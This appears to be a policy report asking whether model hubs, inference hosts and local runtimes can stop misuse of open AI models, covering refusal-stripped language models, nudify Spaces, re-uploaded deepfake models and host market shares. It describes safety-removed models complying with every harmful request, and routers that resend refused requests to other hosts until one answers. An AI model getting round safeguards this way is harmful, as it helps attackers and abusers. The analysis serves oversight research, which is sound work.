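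Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that doesn't refuse requests may write malicious code when asked, but that doesn't prove that anyone designed it to do so. In early October the site took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another version from the same uploader, also without refusals, stayed up behind a gate. Several models from other people that were openly marketed for attacks also stayed up, including one whose creators claim to have tested it producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one.

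The simplest explanation is that someone reported that model and its name made the case for removal clear. If so, the policy mostly affects how uploaders describe their models, since the same weights under a less explicit name would have been harder to object to but just as capable.

These models can do damage. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. But security researchers also need models that will discuss attacks, and Hugging Face itself needed one after the July break-in. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that this just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, felt torn about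 whether hubs should host the resulting models.

### Deepfake tools that the hub runs itself

Software that undresses people in photographs without their consent is much harder to defend. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, tested how well the site enforces this policy (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). They looked at Spaces, small apps on Hugging Face that let anyone try a model in a web browser.

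They first collected the code of the most-liked Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then used a language model to search the code of the Spaces that produce images or video for any checks on inputs or outputs. Only 3 per cent of these Spaces checked outputs, and none checked inputs.

Next they tested the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain one-line request to undress the person. Seven of the nine complied.

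Finally they put up image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people asked for over a week. The apps never produced a picture and returned an error message every time. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which another model sorted into categories:

- 73 per cent of the requests were sexual.
- 83 per cent of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women.
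- 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- 3.6 per cent of the requests involved someone recognisable.

So about 61 per cent of all submissions were attempts to sexualise someone in a picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin call their figure for sexual requests a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use, but it may be too high. They collected no information about users, so they can't tell how many people made the requests, and someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. If people with sexual requests retried more often than people who wanted to restore an old photograph, the true share would be lower. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. But even a much lower share would mean that many visitors use free image-editing apps on the site for something its policy forbids.

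Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over model files. A Space normally runs on Hugging Face's machines, so the company could check every request and refuse the bad ones, as any inference host can. A week after publishing the report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can undress people. It had already found some that could. The organisation believes such a system would substantially reduce the problem. Someone with a copy of the model could still run it elsewhere, but anyone relying on a free browser app would have to find another one.

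The findings also reached the French government. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal content online.

### The models that Civitai banned

Other image models are made to generate images of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. Together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most are small add-ons to a general image model, and about 20 photographs of a person are enough to train one.

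In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and volunteers used the time to copy models to Hugging Face. In July a reporter compared the volunteers' index with a list of deleted models compiled by two University of Zurich researchers, and found that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face. A few were of politicians such as Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock, but the great majority were of female celebrities.

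Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. Its policy explicitly banned non-consensual sexual content but not models of real people, and the same model can produce a portrait or pornography. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found much clearer cases. Dozens of models had explicitly pornographic file names, and at least one sexualised a teenage likeness of an actress. After Transformer sent links to the models it had reviewed, Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the few users who seemed to have uploaded most of them. The company said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

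Hugging Face could have found many of these copies without waiting for reports. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents that is the same for every exact copy. The Zurich list included the hashes, so Hugging Face could have checked its files against them. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes of the models they remove. Comparing hashes would miss altered files, but many of the re-uploads were apparently exact copies, since the volunteers wanted to preserve the originals.

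The copying was also concentrated enough to stop. Wang and colleagues studied an archive site that lists models from many hubs, and found that 2,099 of its harmful image models had copies on Hugging Face, totaling 3,820 files from just 424 accounts. People trying to save the models had moved them from one large company's site to another's, and Hugging Face could have removed them too.

### How much survives removal

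Displacement is the share of blocked users who get the same thing another way. Nobody seems to have measured it directly for model hubs, because that would require tracking users after a removal. The studies measure whether the files survive, which is easier.

The broadest count is by Wang and colleagues, who searched eight hubs up to May 2026 and found 23,947 image models made for purposes that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. This definition is wide, and about three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, which are often legal. More than a third copied protected characters, and only 935 were for imitating real people. They also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately, and 40.76 per cent of the models were mirrored from one hub to another.

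The archive site had 8,318 of these models, all copied from elsewhere. Civitai had already removed 997 of them, or 12 per cent, but they were still available through the archive. A large share of the archive's models arrived on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules. Bulk copying by the archive seems a more likely explanation than the one Wang and colleagues suggest, which is that stricter rules may have led developers to choose another platform. Developers evidently kept publishing on Civitai, where the number of new harmful models hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

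*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied the people who make the pictures by following a 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026. The board had links to 1,451 sexual image models, and a single archive supplied 98.7 per cent of these. The original hub had deleted 63 per cent of the archive's models at least once, but all of those could still be downloaded. That 63 per cent is much higher than the 12 per cent that Wang and colleagues found, probably because people on the board mainly need an archive for models they can no longer get from the hub.

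There is less to measure for language models, because hubs have removed so few. A post on the PyTorch Korea forum on 1 December 2026 described a members' archive shared over BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send files to one another without a central site. The archive held 33 items (about 936 gigabytes), including 23 models without safeguards. Every original was still on Hugging Face.

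| Source | Models counted | Removed by the original hub | Still available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | Models of real people on Civitai, 2025 | At least 50,000 | More than 5,000 found on Hugging Face |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,318 harmful image models in an archive, May 2026 | 997 | All 997 |
| Cui and colleagues | About 1,430 sexual image models linked through an archive, early 2026 | About 900 | All 900 |
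| PyTorch Korea forum | 33 items in a members' archive, December 2026 | None | All 33 |

Wang et al. and Cui et al. looked for removed models in archives, so they could find only the ones that had survived. Their results show that removal often fails, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate. The Civitai figures are more useful for that because they start from the models that were deleted. About a tenth of those turned up on Hugging Face within two months. That is a minimum, since the volunteers were still uploading and other copies may have been elsewhere.

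A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. Volunteers presumably saved the most popular models first, and someone who wants a picture of a famous actress needs only one model of her. Similarly, the BitTorrent archive has only 23 of the thousands of language models without safeguards, but if Hugging Face deleted them all, one good copy would be enough for most purposes. So far the archive looks like a precaution, because its members can still get everything from Hugging Face.

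### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act treats a hub much like any other site that stores its users' files. The hub isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection. It must let people report illegal content and tell uploaders why it removes something. Except for small companies, platforms must also warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Governments may not require a hub to monitor everything it stores. Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, or about $9 million for Hugging Face at its estimated revenue.

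The strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks a service creates for society, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has fewer registered users than that worldwide, though visitors without an account could also count towards the threshold. National regulators such as Arcom do most of the enforcement for platforms below that size.

The Act leaves it to other laws to decide what is illegal, and those laws mostly deal with images. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but a model that could produce such an image isn't itself an image. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban that comes closer to covering models. It would prohibit AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, and systems without reasonable safeguards against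 making them. It was due to apply from 2 December, subject to adoption by the Council of the EU. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as aimed at the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them to make such images, so a hub that only stores someone else's file may fall outside it. Hugging Face would find that argument harder to make about a Space that runs on its own machines.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, which covers "visual depictions". An actress could therefore use it to have intimate sample pictures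 of her removed from a model's page, but probably not to have the model itself removed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil lawsuits over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law.

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the Take It Down Act clearly requires a hub to remove a language model just because it no longer refuses requests. Whether Hugging Face removes such a model therefore depends more on its own policy than on the law.

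### Casual and determined users

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this was different from handing out finished models to everyone. Removing a model from a hub mainly affects people who would use a finished model but wouldn't make one. They search the hub and use one of the first results that runs without much effort. If they find nothing suitable, some will look elsewhere and others will give up. Nobody has counted how many give up, but the 90 per cent fall in the use of Tornado Cash suggests that it could be a lot, even if fear of the sanctions explains part of it.

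Removal affects a determined user much less. Some already have the file, and anyone who knows the archives can find a copy in a few minutes. A group with its own experts can start from an ordinary open-weight model, which no hub has any reason to remove. Refusing a model before anyone has downloaded it hinders even these users somewhat, because only the uploader has a copy. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published. Civitai did roughly the opposite when it announced its ban in advance and left the models up until the ban took effect.

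Determined users can also make pictures for casual ones. On the 4chan board, people who couldn't make the pictures themselves posted a photograph and a request, and a small group of skilled users fulfilled the requests. One of them made 780 of the 24,105 pictures and videos in the study. Removing a model from a hub doesn't affect the people who post requests as long as somebody on the board still has a copy.

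Removing models of particular people also doesn't protect most victims. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 per cent of the pictures and videos showed people who weren't celebrities. A ready-made model of a classmate or colleague rarely exists, and nobody needs one, because newer general models can work from a single photograph. To make this harder, a hub would have to restrict general image and video models that many people use for ordinary work.

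Some people use models without downloading them. Wang and colleagues found that two companies sold access to 3,930 of the harmful image models, which they ran online for customers. If a hub deletes its copy of one of these models, the company can keep running its own.

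## Is the hosting of open models in few hands?

A host, unlike a hub, can see what people do with a model. This matters most for the strongest open language models, which are so large that most people can use them only through a host. But many companies host these models, so if one turns a customer away, the customer can usually find another within minutes.

### Why most people use a host

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026), nearly a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Interconnected. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word), but it uses different ones for different tokens, so the machine has to keep all of them in fast memory. HolboxAI's *GLM-5.2 Inference Endpoint*, a ready-made installation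 for Amazon's cloud, uses a version with 8 bits per parameter. This halves the size, but the model still has to be split across eight data-centre processors.

All that memory costs the same whether the model answers one person or hundreds, so a host that shares it among many customers can charge each very little. Token Monopoly's *Best value GLM 5 API providers* compares 19 hosts of GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size. An app that sends the model 150 million tokens a month and gets 30 million back would pay $246 a month at nine of the hosts and $148 at the cheapest. Eight Nvidia H100 processors, at the early-2025 price of $25,000 each, would cost $200,000, which would pay for 68 years of service at $246 a month. Buying them makes sense only for someone who has far more usage than this app or a strong reason to keep prompts private.

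Hosts also deal with breakdowns and sudden peaks in demand, though some do this much better than others. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 per cent of requests while handling more than a million, whereas others with less traffic responded slowly to almost 5 per cent.

### Who the hosts are, and how concentrated

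Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, host their own models. Specialist hosts such as DeepInfra, Together and Fireworks mainly run models that other companies made. The large clouds do this too. Amazon's AWS, for example, has GLM-5 in its catalogue.

The best public figures on their market shares come from OpenRouter, the router that passes customers' requests to around a hundred hosts. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) gives each host's share of the tokens on 27 November 2026. Squaring the shares gives each host's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

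| Host | Share of tokens | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.7% | 279 |
| Tencent | 12.5% | 156 |
| DeepInfra | 7.8% | 61 |
| Wafer | 5.3% | 28 |
| OpenAI | 4.9% | 24 |
| The next ten | 20.9% | 48 |
| All others | 31.9% | at most 54 |

The fifteen largest hosts contribute 596 points to the index. The remaining hosts share 31.9 per cent of the total, and none can have more than 1.7 per cent, the share of the fifteenth, so together they add at most 31.9 × 1.7 = 54 points. The index is therefore at most 650, which counts as unconcentrated.

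A week earlier, the market would have counted as highly concentrated. Tencent had lost 34.1 percentage points in seven days, so it must have started with 46.6 per cent, and that share alone contributes more than 2,170 points, enough to pass the threshold. Hosts' shares can change this fast because they depend on which models are popular at the time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a leading model version on OpenRouter typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks.

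Free trials can also distort the figures. On 26 August, when the index was about 820, the largest entry in Vantage's list was "Stealth", with 22 per cent of the tokens and no revenue. The name presumably covers models that developers let people try before revealing who made them. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe how Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3-Flash for free under the name Ox-Alpha. People spent days guessing whose it was, so many users were evidently willing to send their prompts to an unknown company.

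These figures combine open and closed models. Leaving out "Stealth" and the hosts that mainly sell closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, gives an index of about 680 for August. This is a rough estimate for open models, since some of the remaining hosts sell closed ones too. The index for 27 November is higher when measured by revenue, at about 1,320, mostly because closed models have high prices. OpenAI had 26.4 per cent of the revenue and Anthropic 17 per cent, while DeepSeek, the largest host by tokens, had 3.9 per cent.

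A bigger problem is that OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer products, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The remaining customers are unusually ready to switch. In August, Amazon's and Microsoft's main hosting services together had about 2 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, but a bank that already rents machines from Amazon would probably buy access to a model there directly. Comparable figures for the clouds' direct sales of open models don't seem to exist. If those sales are large, hosting as a whole could be much more concentrated than OpenRouter's data suggest.

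Data from China also show a wide choice of hosts. Li and colleagues used records from AI Ping, a router that several of them work for, where about 89 per cent of requests came from within China. Of its 29 hosts, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Demand for the models was more concentrated, with a concentration index of about 2,020 across 16 groups of models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated a similar index of 2,086 for companies that sell open or closed models, down from 4,558 in early 2023. Du calls this moderate concentration, using the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but it is high by the current threshold of 1,800.

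### The layers below and above

Hosts depend on processors and data centres, whose supply is far more concentrated than hosting itself. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI processors, is also a host and served 2.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November. Data centres are so expensive that few companies can build them on the largest scale. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to spend about $325 billion on capital investment in 2025. Some specialist hosts own their machines and others rent them from a cloud company, but OpenRouter's figures don't show which hosts own and which rent.

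All the traffic in the table goes through one company, OpenRouter, which passes requests to the hosts. Its volume had reached 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026. OpenRouter could apply the same filter to every request, whichever host it goes to, and it already does this for child sexual abuse material. But a customer can leave by opening an account directly with a host or using another router.

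Routers also make individual hosts easier to bypass. A customer can switch models by changing one line of text, and a router can send a request to a second host if the first one fails. If the router treats a refusal as a failure, a request that one host blocks will go to the next, as with a transaction on Ethereum.

### The same model at different hosts

Customers can't tell from a model's name exactly what a host is running. Hosts compress models to different degrees, use different software and set different limits on request length. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* tested how much this matters for six open models by sending the same tasks to every host of each model. The researchers sent the requests through a router but fixed the host for each one and turned off automatic switching. They repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round.

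Prices for the same model differed across hosts by a factor of up to 8.8, and response times by a factor of up to 68. Every host did perfectly on a simple classification task, but the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems ranged from 40 to 75 per cent across eleven hosts. One host's version of the model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on problems that needed multi-step reasoning.

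Hosts that charged more were generally faster but no more accurate. The median correlation between price and response time within a combination of model and task was −0.61. The correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05. The cheapest host trailed the most accurate one by more than five percentage points in 5 of the 18 combinations, and the most expensive host did so in 3.

Some of these tests were small, and all requests went through one router from one location, so the causes are uncertain. A drop in accuracy could come from compression or from a host cutting off long answers. In 4 of 17 comparable cases, a different host was the cheapest accurate and reliable option 13 days later.

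A safety test of an open model on one host may therefore not show how the model behaves on another. Compression that damages a model's reasoning might also affect its refusals, and a host can add instructions or filters that the customer never sees. Li and colleagues list such "safety wrappers" among the ways hosts can differ, but they measured speed, length limits and errors, not safety. They also found that some hosts reported a failed request as a success and returned an empty answer. The customer may then not know whether a filter blocked the request or the machine broke down.

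Hosts differ in what data they keep. Opper, another router, lists the data practices of the companies that run GLM-5. Novita monitors for abuse but logs nothing, even for that purpose. Z.ai's service in Singapore also monitors and normally logs nothing, but it keeps flagged content for human review. Both could block an obviously harmful prompt, but probably neither would have a record of an attack split into fifty harmless-looking questions.

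No one seems to have systematically compared hosts' filters or identity checks. The method for testing accuracy would work for filters too. A regulator or a router could regularly send each host the same set of prohibited requests and record which ones it answers. Identity checks would be harder to compare, because the tester would have to open accounts under various circumstances, including with false details.

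### What hosts' terms and model licences require

A host can set rules for its customers, change them later, and enforce them by closing accounts. Z.ai's *Terms of Use*, for example, bind users to the company's current guidelines and any it publishes in the future. Such rules may protect a business as well as the public. Databricks' *Terms of Use* for Moonshot's models forbid customers from using the models to develop competing products.

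A developer can also set conditions for hosts through the licence that comes with the weights. Until recently many Chinese developers used the MIT licence, which lets anyone host a model without asking. Some of the strongest new models are more restrictive:

| Model | Who needs approval to host it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies with revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months | To pass a security review by Z.ai |
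| Kimi K3 | Companies with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | A separate agreement with Moonshot |

Both thresholds include the revenue of a host's affiliates. Under the GLM-5.3 clause, which Brand and Lambert quote, Z.ai "reasonably" determines the scope and method of the review. They point out that the licence never defines "affiliates", so some companies may not know whether it applies to them. noze's analysis, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the licence exempts routers that only pass on requests and products that use the model only for specific features.

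The GLM-5.3 clause could be a safety measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But the threshold for review is so high that only very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft meet it, and small hosts are exempt even if they have no filters. The largest companies are probably the hosts most likely to have serious safety teams already. The clause may also be awkward for American companies, because Z.ai (Zhipu) is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it.

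The Kimi K3 licence affects far more hosts. Interconnected calls its $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. On release day, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at the same price. GLM-5, which has been out longer, has 19 hosts. The full licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, also covers modified versions of the model, so a large host can't avoid the agreement by running a version with the refusals removed.

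These licences let developers keep some control they would otherwise lose by publishing the weights. But they work only against companies that a developer could realistically sue, and the K3 licence lets anyone run the model for purely internal purposes without an agreement.

### Supervision by cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al.) proposes record-keeping and customer checks for cloud companies, aimed mainly at the training of very large models. Hosting is harder to supervise this way because a specialist host looks to the cloud company like one customer that runs models all day, even if it has thousands of customers of its own. The cloud company could cut off the whole host but couldn't pick out a single user planning a cyberattack. It could act more precisely by making abuse monitoring a condition of renting machines, as OctoML was in a position to do with Civitai,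 and letting the host decide which requests to block.

If a few cloud companies set the same condition, it would apply to every host that rents from them, but not to hosts with their own data centres. Rules for American clouds might also do little about Chinese hosts. DeepSeek and Tencent alone had 29 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens on 27 November. A strict condition could also lead hosts to block legitimate work, such as investigating break-ins.

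### Chinese models on American machines

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on machines owned by US-based service providers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks it would need six months to replace one of them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in the developers' sales figures.

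The chairs compare these models to equipment from Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is fair on the cost of replacement. But a company in China doesn't receive the prompts when an American host runs its model, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk to users' data. They worry more about hidden behaviour in the models, and about companies coming to depend on future versions that may have stricter licences.

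*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a list of the models a product contains. Separately, the Trump administration is considering whether to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026).

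Hosts could make such rules easier to enforce because they know which files they load, though a renamed derivative model would be harder to identify. The rules would address where a model comes from and would do little to stop people from misusing it. If the government went further and barred American hosts from running Chinese models, some customers would probably go to hosts in China or run the models themselves. American companies would then see less of what those customers were doing.

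The committees also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A host could have seen the requests, and perhaps stopped them, only if the attacker used a hosted version rather than running the model privately.

### Are hosts chokepoints?

An individual host passes only one of the three tests for a chokepoint. It can see and refuse prompts, but it usually has a modest share of the traffic, and its customers can easily leave. Large companies may find leaving harder because they have signed contracts and built their software around a particular service, but they are also less likely to use a model for crime.

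Even good filters lose much of their effect when users can keep trying other hosts. Suppose each host blocks 90 per cent of harmful requests, independently of the others. Someone who tries one host then gets an answer 10 per cent of the time. This rises to 52 per cent with seven hosts, and to 86 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁹) with all 19 hosts of GLM-5. Many filters probably miss the same requests, which would lower these figures, but a single host with no filter would raise them to 100 per cent.

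Hosts as a group are much harder to avoid than any single host, at least for the largest models, because the alternative is to buy or rent eight or more expensive processors. If all hosts blocked the same customers and requests, they would nearly be a chokepoint. It would be hard to get dozens of competitors in several countries to do that, but a developer could set common rules for the hosts of its own model. Almost every large host needs Moonshot's agreement to offer Kimi K3, so Moonshot could require them all to use the same filter and report serious abuse. The published licence doesn't require this, and hosts with revenue below $20 million would be exempt anyway.

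## Does running a model on one's own machine escape central control?

A host can refuse a request because the request arrives on its machines. When someone runs a model on their own machine, their requests never reach a host, so no host can read them or close an account over them. But the user still needs a model file, a runtime and a processor, and a few organisations supply most of these.

### What a home computer can run

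A local model needs a runtime, a file in a format that the runtime can read, and enough fast memory to hold the weights. To produce each token, the processor reads every weight that the model uses for that token, so the top speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 38 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An Apple computer with an M4 Max chip reads 400 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model, and produce a token, about 10.5 times a second. That is faster than most people read. Nvidia's H100 processor produces about 90 tokens a second, but costs twenty times as much and draws forty times the power.

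GLM-5.2 reads only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, which is 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. By the same formula, the Apple chip could produce 20 tokens a second. But the whole model must fit in memory, and it takes up about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits.

The table combines April 2026 prices from *OpenJarvis* (2026), a test of personal AI on seven kinds of hardware, with figures for a gaming card from the research group Epoch AI. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 needs roughly ten H100s at 8 bits per parameter. The last row uses that estimate and the early-2025 price of $25,000 per H100.

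| Hardware | Price | Largest models it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 9070 XT graphics card, or Mac Mini M4 | $599 or $999 | About 9 billion parameters |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | Under $2,500 (2025) | About 33 billion |
| Ryzen AI Max, Mac Studio M4 Max or RTX 6000 Pro | $1,999 to $8,900 | About 120 billion |
| Ten H100 processors | About $250,000 | GLM-5.2 |

### How far home models trail the frontier

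In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

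That figure is more than a year old, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research up to late October 2026, has no newer one for consumer hardware. The newer measurements cover open models of any size. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and in October the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. The leading open model in the hacking comparison was GLM-5.3, which is presumably about as large as GLM-5.2. A model small enough for a gaming card would therefore trail by at least six months in hacking, and probably more. For general ability, a lag of around a year seems a reasonable working estimate.

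So if every host blocked a newly dangerous capability, people with a gaming card might have to wait about a year to use it at home. The wait would be shorter for anyone who could afford a rack of data-centre processors.

### How much use is local

Nobody seems to know what share of model use is local. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of how efficiently local models use power, and Lee and colleagues both state that most requests to language models go to the cloud, but neither gives a percentage. Local use is hard to measure because a model can run on someone's machine without sending usage data to anyone. Download counts don't help much because they don't show how often people use a model after downloading it.

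Local models could probably handle far more than they do. According to *Intelligence per Watt*, the share of comparisons in which a local model matched or beat a frontier model rose from 23.2 per cent in 2023 to 71.3 per cent in 2025. But the comparisons used single questions about everyday topics or reasoning problems, which are easier than the long tasks people now give to coding agents.

Local models often do badly as coding agents. In March 2026, Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, blamed this on a long, fragile chain of components from different developers. He warned users, in a passage Willison quotes, that what they are seeing is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". Many people would rather pay a host to deal with these problems.

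### Who maintains llama.cpp

Gerganov wrote in his first notes on llama.cpp that the program was "hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly (reproduced in Willison, 2026). By March 2026 it ran 104 families of models on 17 kinds of hardware. To find out who develops the program, Lee and colleagues sorted the 7,681 code changes accepted in its first three years by the files they modified. They identified contributors' employers from project membership, email addresses and profiles, and read company statements and project discussions to understand the motives.

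Individuals made about 65 per cent of the changes in the earliest months and about 30 per cent by 2026. Companies and the core team made up the difference. The project has grown a lot, so individuals may still be doing as much as before, but they no longer make most of the changes.

The companies that make the models do very little of the work to support them. Lee and colleagues found that, among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median number contributed by a model's own maker was zero. Only seven companies, including IBM, Google and Tencent, contributed any changes to model support. Support for each kind of hardware received a median of 40 changes, compared with 5 for each model family. Chip makers have a good reason to help, because their chips are easier to sell when a popular program runs well on them. A developer that also sells access to its model has less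 to gain from people running it on their own machines.

Nvidia's role is less obvious than its market share suggests. The code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, has had about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as the code for Apple's chips. But Nvidia's engineers made only a minority of them, and the most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Nvidia has put more effort into Vulkan, a graphics interface meant to work on any company's hardware. Its share of the Vulkan changes rose from almost none to about half by 2026. One of Nvidia's changes added support for a feature that exists only on its own hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers could follow.

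Lee and colleagues see this as steering a neutral system towards one company's products. That seems fair, but someone with an AMD card can still run the same models, perhaps more slowly than on a comparable Nvidia card.

Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in June 2023 to support the project, with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, with a promise of long-term support and the code still under its permissive MIT licence. Hugging Face's staff had already contributed the script that converts models for llama.cpp and a feature that downloads them straight from the company's hub. Lee and colleagues argue that Hugging Face has power here without needing to block anything, because it influences which models people find and how they convert and load them.

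### Is Hugging Face an obligatory passage point?

Lee and colleagues describe Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point". One way to test this description is to suppose the company wanted to stop people from running a particular model.

It could do nothing about existing copies, because a downloaded model and an installed runtime work without an internet connection. It could remove support for the model from the next version of llama.cpp, but users could keep the old version, and anyone could publish a copy of the code with the support restored. If the target were a model whose refusals someone had stripped out, llama.cpp would normally have to drop support for the original model too, because the two have the same design.

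Hugging Face has more influence over models with a new design, because someone has to write the code to run them. *Silicon Showdown* (2026), a study of language models on consumer hardware, found a delay between the release of new open models and support for them in the fastest runtimes. If llama.cpp's core team refused to support a model, that delay would grow. Volunteers could add support in their own copy, but keeping it up to date is hard because the project has accepted about seven changes a day on average and added seven new Chinese model designs in the first quarter of 2026.

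Even so, a refusal would probably only delay a popular model. Its developer could write the code, and there are other runtimes, including Apple's MLX. Hugging Face is therefore close to an obligatory passage point for people who want new models to work easily and soon, but not for those content with a model that already runs.

Lee and colleagues propose policies that would reduce the dependence on Hugging Face. They want the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how far local AI relies on one company's formats, and they want public money for maintaining runtimes. They also suggest requiring developers of large open models to supply conversion scripts and tested code for at least one kind of hardware that doesn't use CUDA. These measures would probably help competition, but they would also make it harder to use the runtime to delay a dangerous model, because more people could add support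 for that model.

### Why people leave hosted services

Cost is a weaker reason to run models locally than it may seem. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100 hardware ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending largely on how busy the machine was. A privately owned machine may be idle most of the day, which raises its cost per token. But a small model on a computer someone already owns costs little beyond electricity.

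Privacy is a better reason to run a model on one's own machine. A company may not be allowed to send patient records or a client's documents to an outside provider, and some people don't want anyone to read their conversations.

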